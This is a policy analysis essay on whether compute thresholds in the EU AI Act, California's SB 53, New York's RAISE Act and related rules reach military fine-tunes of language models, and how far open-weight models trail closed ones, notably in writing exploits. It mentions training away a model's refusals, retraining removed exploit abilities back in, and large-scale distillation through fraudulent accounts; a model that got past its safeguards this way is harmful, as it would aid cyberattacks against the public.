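New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses almost the same definition. An earlier version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and set a computing-cost threshold of $100 million for other models. Lawmakers removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The distillation clause could have mattered for military models, because distillation can transfer some of a large model's abilities to one that took far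 less computing to train.

Both states also apply a revenue test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones only have to publish a transparency report that meets less stringent requirements.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same figure of 10^26 operations. It required companies to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

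### Counting the new training or the whole lineage

A rule can count only the computing that a modifier adds, or all the computing used to produce the model's weights, including the original pretraining. For a small fine-tune, the second total is far larger than the first. The table applies both methods to SALUTE.

| Rule | Threshold | SALUTE's own training | Including the base model's pretraining |
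|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 1/77 of the threshold | 17 times the threshold |
| EU, modifier becomes the provider | A third of the base model's compute, here about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1/440 | Does not apply |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 1/7,700 | About 1/6 |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP | 1/77,000 | About 1/60 |

Counting the compute of the whole lineage changes only the first result. Salute-LLM then qualifies as a general-purpose model, which it clearly is, since it still answers general questions about as well as its base model. But Park and colleagues do not become its provider, because the one-third rule counts only the compute they added. The base model was trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, so neither it nor Salute-LLM used enough training compute for the Act to presume a systemic risk.

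The EU uses both methods. A provider must include the computing used to produce any weights it took from an existing model when working out whether its own model crosses 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission counts only the computing used for the modification when deciding whether a modifier is a provider at all.

This combination appears to leave a gap. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, over the systemic-risk threshold. But the first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless the Commission decided that the modification had changed the model significantly or designated the model as posing systemic risk.

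The guidelines also specify which computing counts towards the cumulative total. Generating private synthetic data counts, including examples that the developer later discards. Failed experiments, tests of the finished model and the training of a larger model that the developer distils do not count. For SALUTE, a provider would therefore include the computing used to generate the training questions and answers, but not the computing used to train the extra versions that Park and colleagues made for comparison. Including everything would make SALUTE's total at most a few times larger, still far below any of the thresholds.

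The EU's treatment of a fine-tuned model also depends on who does the fine-tuning. When the original provider modifies its own model, or someone else does so on its behalf, the EU treats the result as the same model, and the provider's duties continue. This rule would cover a government edition trained by Anthropic or OpenAI if no military exemption applied. Fine-tuning through an API is less clear. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor. The company offering the API usually controls them, so an army that uploaded examples to OpenAI might not count as a modifier.

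### A small fine-tune of a very large model

The difference between the counting methods matters most when the base model is above every threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases the weights. A defence contractor then fine-tunes the model on military material with 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly what SALUTE's training would take on a model 25 times as large, and it adds 0.015% to the total compute.

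In the EU, the contractor would become a provider only if its fine-tuning took about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, over 2,000 times what it actually used. If it could not estimate the original model's compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 110 times what it used. The original company would have to evaluate its own model and reduce the risks.

The guidelines also imply that this company should consider the risks of small modifications in advance, because they justify the one-third rule partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risks. This is sensible for predictable changes, such as someone training away the model's refusals. But the company cannot test a military version it has never seen, and an army has no reason to tell it that one exists.

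In California, the contractor's version would count as a frontier model because the total includes the original training run, but the contractor may not be a "frontier developer". The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* summarises New York's term as a person who has trained a frontier model, which might seem to include a contractor that fine-tuned one. California's full definition also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that a contractor that added 3 × 10^22 FLOP does not meet this requirement, so only the original company owes duties.

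The answer is probably the same in New York, which copied much of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list does not mention fine-tuning, however. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the compute total includes modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could also describe a company that starts from someone else's weights. If a court did treat the contractor as a frontier developer, the revenue test would exempt a start-up from the heaviest duties but not a company the size of Lockheed Martin.

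### Is compute a good trigger?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A regulator cannot examine every model, so it needs a way to pick out the few developers worth examining. Evaluations and risk assessments can then show which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue against using it alone to choose those safeguards. If thresholds work this way, missing SALUTE is not a failure, because the filter is designed to find companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba, not to track what other people do with their models.

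The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often outperform much larger ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, released only seven months earlier. By the usual formula, Falcon took about five times as much computing to train.

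The military tests partly support both sides. Salute-LLM came close to GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about defence, although all the training behind it adds up to only a sixth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. This fits Hooker's argument, at least for factual knowledge. But in WARBENCH, the test of military planning, the untuned small models fell far behind the best closed ones, and fine-tuning on doctrine seems unlikely to close that gap. So compute still seems to be a rough guide to which models can plan well, though it seems to be a poor one for questions about doctrine.

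Heim has since co-written *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which updates the defence. It finds that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Developers now also improve models by using synthetic data, by having models learn from their own attempts during training, and by letting them reason for longer before they answer. This longer reasoning happens after training, so a training threshold does not count it. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is in use, but only for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach that level.

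The EU's threshold no longer covers so few models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on press reports of an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

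Updating the threshold as Erben and colleagues advise would raise it even further above the compute used to train the base models in most military projects. A higher threshold makes sense for a filter aimed at the most advanced developers, but it does not help people who worry about adaptations that need little computing power.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) has the more basic objection that lawmakers built the AI Act around what an AI system is for, then later gave general-purpose models separate rules that depend on "unidimensional" compute thresholds. That criticism is particularly relevant to military fine-tuning, which can change a model's purpose completely while barely changing its training compute. California's lawmakers also recognised the limits of a high threshold, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one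 day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Could a lower threshold catch military fine-tunes?

A threshold that counts only new training would have to be as low as about 10^19 FLOP to cover ChatBIT and the third version of the US Army's TRACLM. Universities, hospitals, law firms and hobbyists also fine-tune models with about this much compute.

Nobody knows exactly how many civilian models such a rule would cover, but the number would be large. The Stack reported that when the Commission published its guidelines, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Many are probably compressed copies or tiny experiments, but if only one in twenty had used 10^19 FLOP of new training, the rule would cover 5,000 models from a single family.

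The Commission faced a much milder version of this problem when it set the criterion for general-purpose models. Its draft put the criterion at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. Even the draft figure was almost eight times SALUTE's upper bound.

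Applying a low threshold to the whole lineage would not help either, because it would cover anyone who made a trivial change to a large open-weight model, including the people behind most of those Qwen derivatives.

Compute thresholds cannot single out military fine-tuning, because a FLOP count does not show what the training is for. The team from Orange and Ouest-France that adapted Mistral-7B to French defence, for example, trained it on military documents and ordinary press articles in the same run. Some military versions of existing models need no new training at all, so even a very low threshold would miss them.

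A rule could combine a low compute threshold with a test of the training data, as the 2023 order did for biology. But military text is harder to define than biological sequences. The military text used for SALUTE consisted of public manuals and defence news, which a historian or a newspaper might use for an ordinary project. A rule for models trained "mainly" on military data would probably have missed SALUTE, because more than two-thirds of its fine-tuning examples were general. Lawmakers could drop the word "mainly", but then whether the rule covered a model would depend almost entirely on the definition of military data rather than the compute threshold.

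A threshold could be more useful for the few military projects that need a lot of new training. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP for modifications would cover a model like the Israeli military's if it started from an existing one, since a single pass through the military's archive would take an estimated 8 × 10^22 FLOP. It would probably also cover reinforcement learning on the scale of R1, which an army might one day use to train a model for cyberattacks. Relatively few civilian fine-tunes are that large. The EU's one-third rule would miss both projects, so a fixed threshold would be an improvement if lawmakers wanted to know about such projects. Chatbots trained on doctrine would still be far below the threshold.

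## Do AI laws with compute thresholds apply to armed forces?

AI laws with compute thresholds mostly don't apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, however much computing went into them. California and New York have no general military exclusion, but their laws apply to companies that train the largest models, not to armed forces that use or adapt them. Even if lawmakers lowered the thresholds far enough to cover a project like SALUTE, an army that did the same work itself would almost certainly still have no duties under these laws.

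### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The exclusion depends on the systems' purpose, not on who supplies or uses them, so it applies to a private contractor as much as to an army. For example, the French gendarmerie is a military force with police duties, and the Act covers the AI it uses to investigate burglaries.

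The exclusion grew while lawmakers negotiated the Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned only military purposes. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group, noted that the EU treaties seem to distinguish "military" from "defence", so adding the word "defence" probably widened the exclusion. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the final wording, which also covers national security, in the last stage of their talks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but did not change the exclusion.

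It is unclear whether the Act's military exclusion covers the models to which the compute thresholds apply. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The thresholds apply to models, but the military exclusion mentions only systems. This may be deliberate, because the exclusion for scientific research, in the same article, mentions both. However, Article 2(3) also provides that the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. A court would therefore probably also exclude a model that a defence ministry had commissioned. This is less certain for a defence model that a company trains on its own initiative and then tries to sell.

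### Three cases under EU law

Suppose the French armed forces take a model that Mistral AI sells to the public and fine-tune it on defence documents. The EU AI Act does not cover a system sold for civilian purposes when someone uses it for military ones, "with or without modification", according to *Recital 24* in the Act's explanatory introduction. The armed forces therefore have no obligations under the Act for their version, even if fine-tuning took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Mistral AI keeps its duties for the model it sells to everyone else, but it does not have to test or document the military version.

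The result is probably the same if Mistral AI does the fine-tuning for the ministry. The Commission's guidelines would normally treat the new version as the same model, with the same duties, but the exclusion applies to companies as well as armies.

Whether the Act applies depends much more on whether only the armed forces use the result. Mistral AI's agreement with the French ministry also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, which does civilian research as well as nuclear weapons work. Under the recital, a system supplied for both excluded and ordinary purposes falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. The armed forces can still use that system for defence without following the Act. The same rules would apply to an American-style government edition sold in Europe to tax offices as well as armies.

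Suppose a contractor builds a model only for defence ministries and trains it with twice the compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The products built on it are outside the Act, and the model probably is too, in which case the contractor would have none of the systemic-risk duties. If it later sold the model to a bank, it would have the ordinary duties of a provider from then on.

In the third case, an army lends its intelligence chatbot to the police, who use it to search the files of a fraud investigation. Under the recital, a military system used for another purpose, even temporarily, falls within the Act. Whoever uses it for the new purpose, here the police and not the army or its contractor, must make sure that it complies, unless it already does.

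That could be difficult because, depending on the use, the police might need to show what data went into the system and how its makers tested it, and an army may refuse to share either. The Act covers the chatbot because of what the police do with it, and the duties have little to do with training compute. A police force that uses a small military derivative unchanged has not trained a model, so the one-third rule doesn't affect it.

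The police could avoid these duties if the investigation counted as national security. The recital puts law enforcement and "public security" within the Act and national security outside it, but a terrorism investigation can involve all three. IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a summary of the Verfassungsblog article, warns that the distinction is hard to make in practice and could create legal uncertainty.

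### How California and New York treat the Pentagon

The New York and California laws don't apply to military users, because only a "person" who trains a frontier model can be a frontier developer. Neither law exempts military users by name. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, defines a person with a list of individuals, companies and other private bodies. The list ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert", so the Pentagon does not seem to qualify. The bill explicitly exempts university research and Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. California's law, SB 53, does not define "person", but under the US Constitution a state generally cannot regulate federal agencies unless Congress agrees.

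Companies that supply the Pentagon are still covered, and the law may even apply to the versions they make for government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it supplies a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model to a third party. A version retrained to refuse fewer military requests might count. The report would have to list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and large developers would also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

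The public might learn little from such a report. Each large developer decides, in its published framework, which modifications are substantial enough to require one. It can also remove details to protect national security, although it must keep the full text for five years and, where possible, explain why it removed them. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, so a Pentagon contract that forbade disclosure could override the duty to publish.

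Both states also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Under the exemption, a developer does not have to assess the risk that a lawful American military operation using its model will kill many people. The exemption does not cover unlawful federal activity or anything a foreign army does, so a company that supplies both the American and the French armed forces has to consider the French use but not lawful American use.

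Accidents are a partial exception. Both laws treat a loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident if it kills or injures someone. This part of the definition doesn't depend on catastrophic risk, so the federal exemption does not seem to apply. A company would have 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York. But the company might never hear about it. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what users do with Claude on Pentagon networks. Even if a company did find out, federal secrecy rules could stop it from telling a state office.

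These duties may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

### Separate federal rules for national security

The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered companies that supplied the Pentagon, but the order dealt with military AI separately. Subsection 4.8 called for a memorandum on AI in national security systems, as the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Biden (2024) issued it a year later as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the nearly 40-page memorandum as the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then.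 Guidance published with it restricted particular uses of AI.

The memorandum stayed in force for more than a year longer than the order, until President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets no compute threshold. It directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allows them to customise models themselves or have companies do it. It also directs the military and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges for sharing data and models, so one agency could share a fine-tuned model with several others without any outside regulator learning of it.

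The memorandum does require some safeguards. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, agencies must test them, and commanders remain accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties. It gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and 120 days to propose standard test methods. The governance policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Some of the rules will be in a classified annex.

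Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from the fear that a company could do this. This requirement makes it harder to rely on the original developer for oversight. For example, even if a law required the developer to fix a dangerous fault, the developer would need the Pentagon's permission to change the copy on a military network.

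Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changes. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees it as part of the administration's shift from a relatively hands-off approach towards caution. EPIC is right that the memorandum cancelled existing guidance before its replacement was ready. Whether the new rules are weaker depends mostly on the policy and the annex, which the public will not be able to read in full.

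### A human rights treaty and China's public-service rules

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up an international convention on AI that has no compute threshold but still excludes armed forces. Article 3(4) reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Article 3(2) lets governments choose not to apply the convention to national security activities, on the understanding that they still follow international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

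The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes defence outright, but its exemption for national security has conditions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption", a description that fits the defence exclusion better. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary policing, as well as systems with both security and other uses when the intended use is not national security. The defence wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work.

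The convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so it does not count towards the three. The EU also declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which has its own military exclusion.

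China's rules have a similar effect without a military exclusion. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 leaves out organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. DeepSeek has to follow the measures for its public chatbot, but a military unit that runs a DeepSeek model on a closed network does not. The measures don't set a compute threshold.

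### Why lawmakers leave armed forces out

The EU's AI Act excludes military uses of AI, mainly for legal reasons. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Act is based mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Recital 24 also argues that international law is a more suitable framework for AI used with lethal force. Governments would probably have opposed an Act that let the EU inspect their weapons, so including armed forces might have prevented it from passing.

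Secrecy is another reason, because the Act requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents. An enemy could use such information about a military model to learn what an army knows or how to deceive its software. But secrecy is a better argument against publication than against oversight. A government could give cleared inspectors access to a military model, much as parliamentary committees oversee intelligence agencies.

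Governments also want to decide for themselves how to defend their countries. They worry that outside rules would slow them down while a rival ignored those rules. This concern has some merit for weapons and cyber operations, but much less for a chatbot that fills out travel forms.

### What the exclusions permit

Critics of the EU's exclusion mainly object to its breadth. According to IViR's summary, the exclusion goes against earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government ordered telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies. By the same reasoning, the EU could probably have kept some duties for companies that train or supply national security AI while exempting the agencies themselves. Instead, the Act exempts both. A future ruling might narrow the exclusion, but until then a contractor can rely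 on its plain wording.

The exclusion also covers the Act's bans on some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, so those bans do not apply to a system used only for national security. A government that wants to avoid the Act therefore has a reason to describe a surveillance project as national security. Other laws, including its own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, may still limit what it does.

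Another worry is that tools built under the exclusion will move into ordinary policing. Statewatch's *Cop out*, which is mostly about police and border agencies, argues that AI can make discriminatory policing appear objective. If a European army trained a model on intercepted conversations, as Israel's Unit 8200 did, and the police later used it to assess suspects, the Act would apply from that moment. But the army would already have collected the data and trained the model without following the Act, and nobody outside might know where the tool came from.

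Removing the exclusion would change little for most of the military projects described so far, though, because their training compute is far below the thresholds. The exclusion matters more for a large model built only for defence, or for a government edition of a model already above the systemic-risk threshold, because it could prevent any civilian regulator from seeing an evaluation of the version that soldiers use.

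### Does the law of war fill the gap?

Defenders of the exclusions reply that armed forces already answer to stricter law than software companies. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires commanders to take precautions before attacking. These rules apply whether an officer chooses a target alone or with AI, and soldiers can go to prison for serious violations.

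Many countries must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. China, France and South Korea are parties, but the United States and Israel are not. The Pentagon still reviews weapons under its own policy. For a drone that selects targets with a fine-tuned vision model, such a review could be much more relevant than a count of training FLOP.

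But many of the models that armed forces adapt are not weapons. A model that answers questions about doctrine or summarises intelligence may never get a review, even if officers use its summaries to choose targets. Some lawyers argue that software used in targeting counts as a means or method of warfare, but governments decide this for themselves and rarely publish the results. A review can also go out of date when an army retrains a model or switches to a new base model.

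The law of war mostly governs what people do, not how well their software works. It does not require an army to publish a model's error rate, check what the base model learned from its original training data or protect the weights from theft. It also does not cover everyday peacetime uses. The AI Act treats software that helps decide promotions as high-risk when a civilian employer uses it. An army that ranked its officers with a similar tool might be exempt, and the law of war has no rule about unfair promotions.

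Punishment is also a weak way to find faults in a model. Even the best model in WARBENCH sometimes proposed plans that broke the laws of war. If a commander approved an unlawful strike because a model had failed to mention that a building was a hospital, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the commander knew. Testing might have found the fault before it harmed anyone, but the law of war has no general rule requiring anyone to test a planning chatbot before officers use it.

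## Does limiting the training of the largest models still limit military versions?

Limiting the training of the largest models still limits military versions, but mostly by delaying them. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on a broad set of tests, and open models seemed to trail further in cyberattack skills. A delay like that can matter a great deal when two sides are racing to find the same software flaws, but it makes almost no difference to an army that wants help with paperwork.

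### The ceiling argument

A military derivative inherits most of its reasoning, coding and language ability from its base model. Fine-tuning on doctrine mainly teaches it facts, vocabulary and a style of answering. So if a few companies or governments decide who gets the most capable base models, they limit every derivative's abilities without having to find the armies doing the fine-tuning.

They would also have few training runs to watch, because few organisations can afford to pretrain a leading model.

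The military tests fit this argument. EdgeRunner 20B scored close to GPT-5 on recalling doctrine, but in WARBENCH the small open-weight models scored far below the closed ones on planning.

Limiting the training of the largest models restricts military versions only if armed forces cannot download a comparable base model and nobody can improve a model much after pretraining. Both conditions are less likely to hold now than they were in 2023.

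### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

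This gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing model could be longer.

In cybersecurity, Barry estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The research group Epoch AI had combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China), scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its score was between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5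 from April (162). The newest closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The cyber gap looks twice as long partly because of when Barry measured it. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, the model was only four or five months behind.

Two government bodies have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covered software, science and mathematics as well as cyber. A further comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated the public ones from those whose questions are secret.

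| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | Various | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | Various | 8–10 months |

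The longer lag on private tests suggests that public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models. Developers can train a model on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. It scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as the leading American models. But it scored only 42% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. An army's own work is more like the private test, so the lag for military use is probably longer than three months.

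The gap between open-weight and frontier models shows no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four months for models since January 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended an earlier trend and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

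By all these estimates, open-weight models catch up with any given closed model within a year. Keeping a closed model from an army therefore only delays the army's access to that level of ability.

### What developers can add after pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys early evidence on techniques for improving finished models, such as connecting a model to tools, writing better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

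By that reckoning, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with

5 × (3 × 10^24) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although almost none of the extra computing ever took place. But each gain applies to particular tests, and several techniques together don't simply multiply. Developers have since built many of them into their products, so an army that added them today would gain less.

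GLM-5.3 is a much more recent example. SemiAnalysis reports that Zhipu made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21%. Zhipu reported 54% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

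Different teams ran those two tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A limit on new pretraining runs would not have prevented this improvement.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar history. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing used for later training, much of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs rose from 56% to 61%, a much smaller gain than GLM-5.3's in hacking. Later training seems to help most with skills that a developer focuses on and software can score.

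Most armies could not repeat this work because they lack the specialist teams and computing power of Zhipu and Moonshot, but they don't need to, since both companies publish the resulting weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and, as a precaution, reduced it before releasing the weights. An army with the weights could try to train the ability back in, though it is unclear how hard that would be.

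An existing model can also do more with more computing power at run time. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task models could complete, based on the hours a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million, The Decoder reports. Since 2024, the length of task models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months as new models have appeared. At that pace, it would take about ten months of new models to match the gain from using five times the tokens.

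Armies can also let a weaker model try repeatedly. AISI has a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). If Kimi's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

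1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

about the same as a single attempt by one of the best models. One success is thin evidence for a 10% rate, though, and on a real network the first failures might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders at all.

Repeated attempts also don't help with a step that the model never completes. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The ceiling argument still holds for abilities like this, at least until someone trains the base model further.

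### Can distillation get around a limit?

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may let a developer gain some of the other model's ability without paying for the research and computing used to build it. The published Chinese military cases are small.

The largest alleged cases involve companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange came to 1,000 tokens, one pass through all of them with a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's R1 does, would take

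6 × (37 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9) ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about one twenty-eighth of the lowest EU threshold. The figure of 1,000 tokens is a guess, but even ten times as many would stay below that threshold. Distillation on this scale would add little to a count of training compute.

People disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that distilled models appear comparable to the original only on selected benchmarks and do not match its full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as an example. The longer lag on private tests fits the memorandum's view. GLM-5.3's hacking scores fit Lebovic's better, but a model can be good at something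 for reasons unrelated to distillation.

A developer can protect a model from distillation by not offering it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to selected partners. Five months later, an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found similarly strong hacking abilities in Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu may have learned from public American models that were nearly as good, or it may not have needed them. In either case, withholding the best model did not keep its hacking abilities rare for long.

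### A government can withhold a model and still use it

Limits on who may have a model do not necessarily apply to the government that imposes them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the combination a licensing system in practice.

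According to Cyber Security News, the action suspended foreign entities' access to the models, Mythos and Fable. Such an export control restricts transfers to foreigners but does not by itself stop an American agency from using the same model. It is unclear whether any agency used either model during those 19 days, though the National Security Agency had reportedly used Mythos earlier that year.

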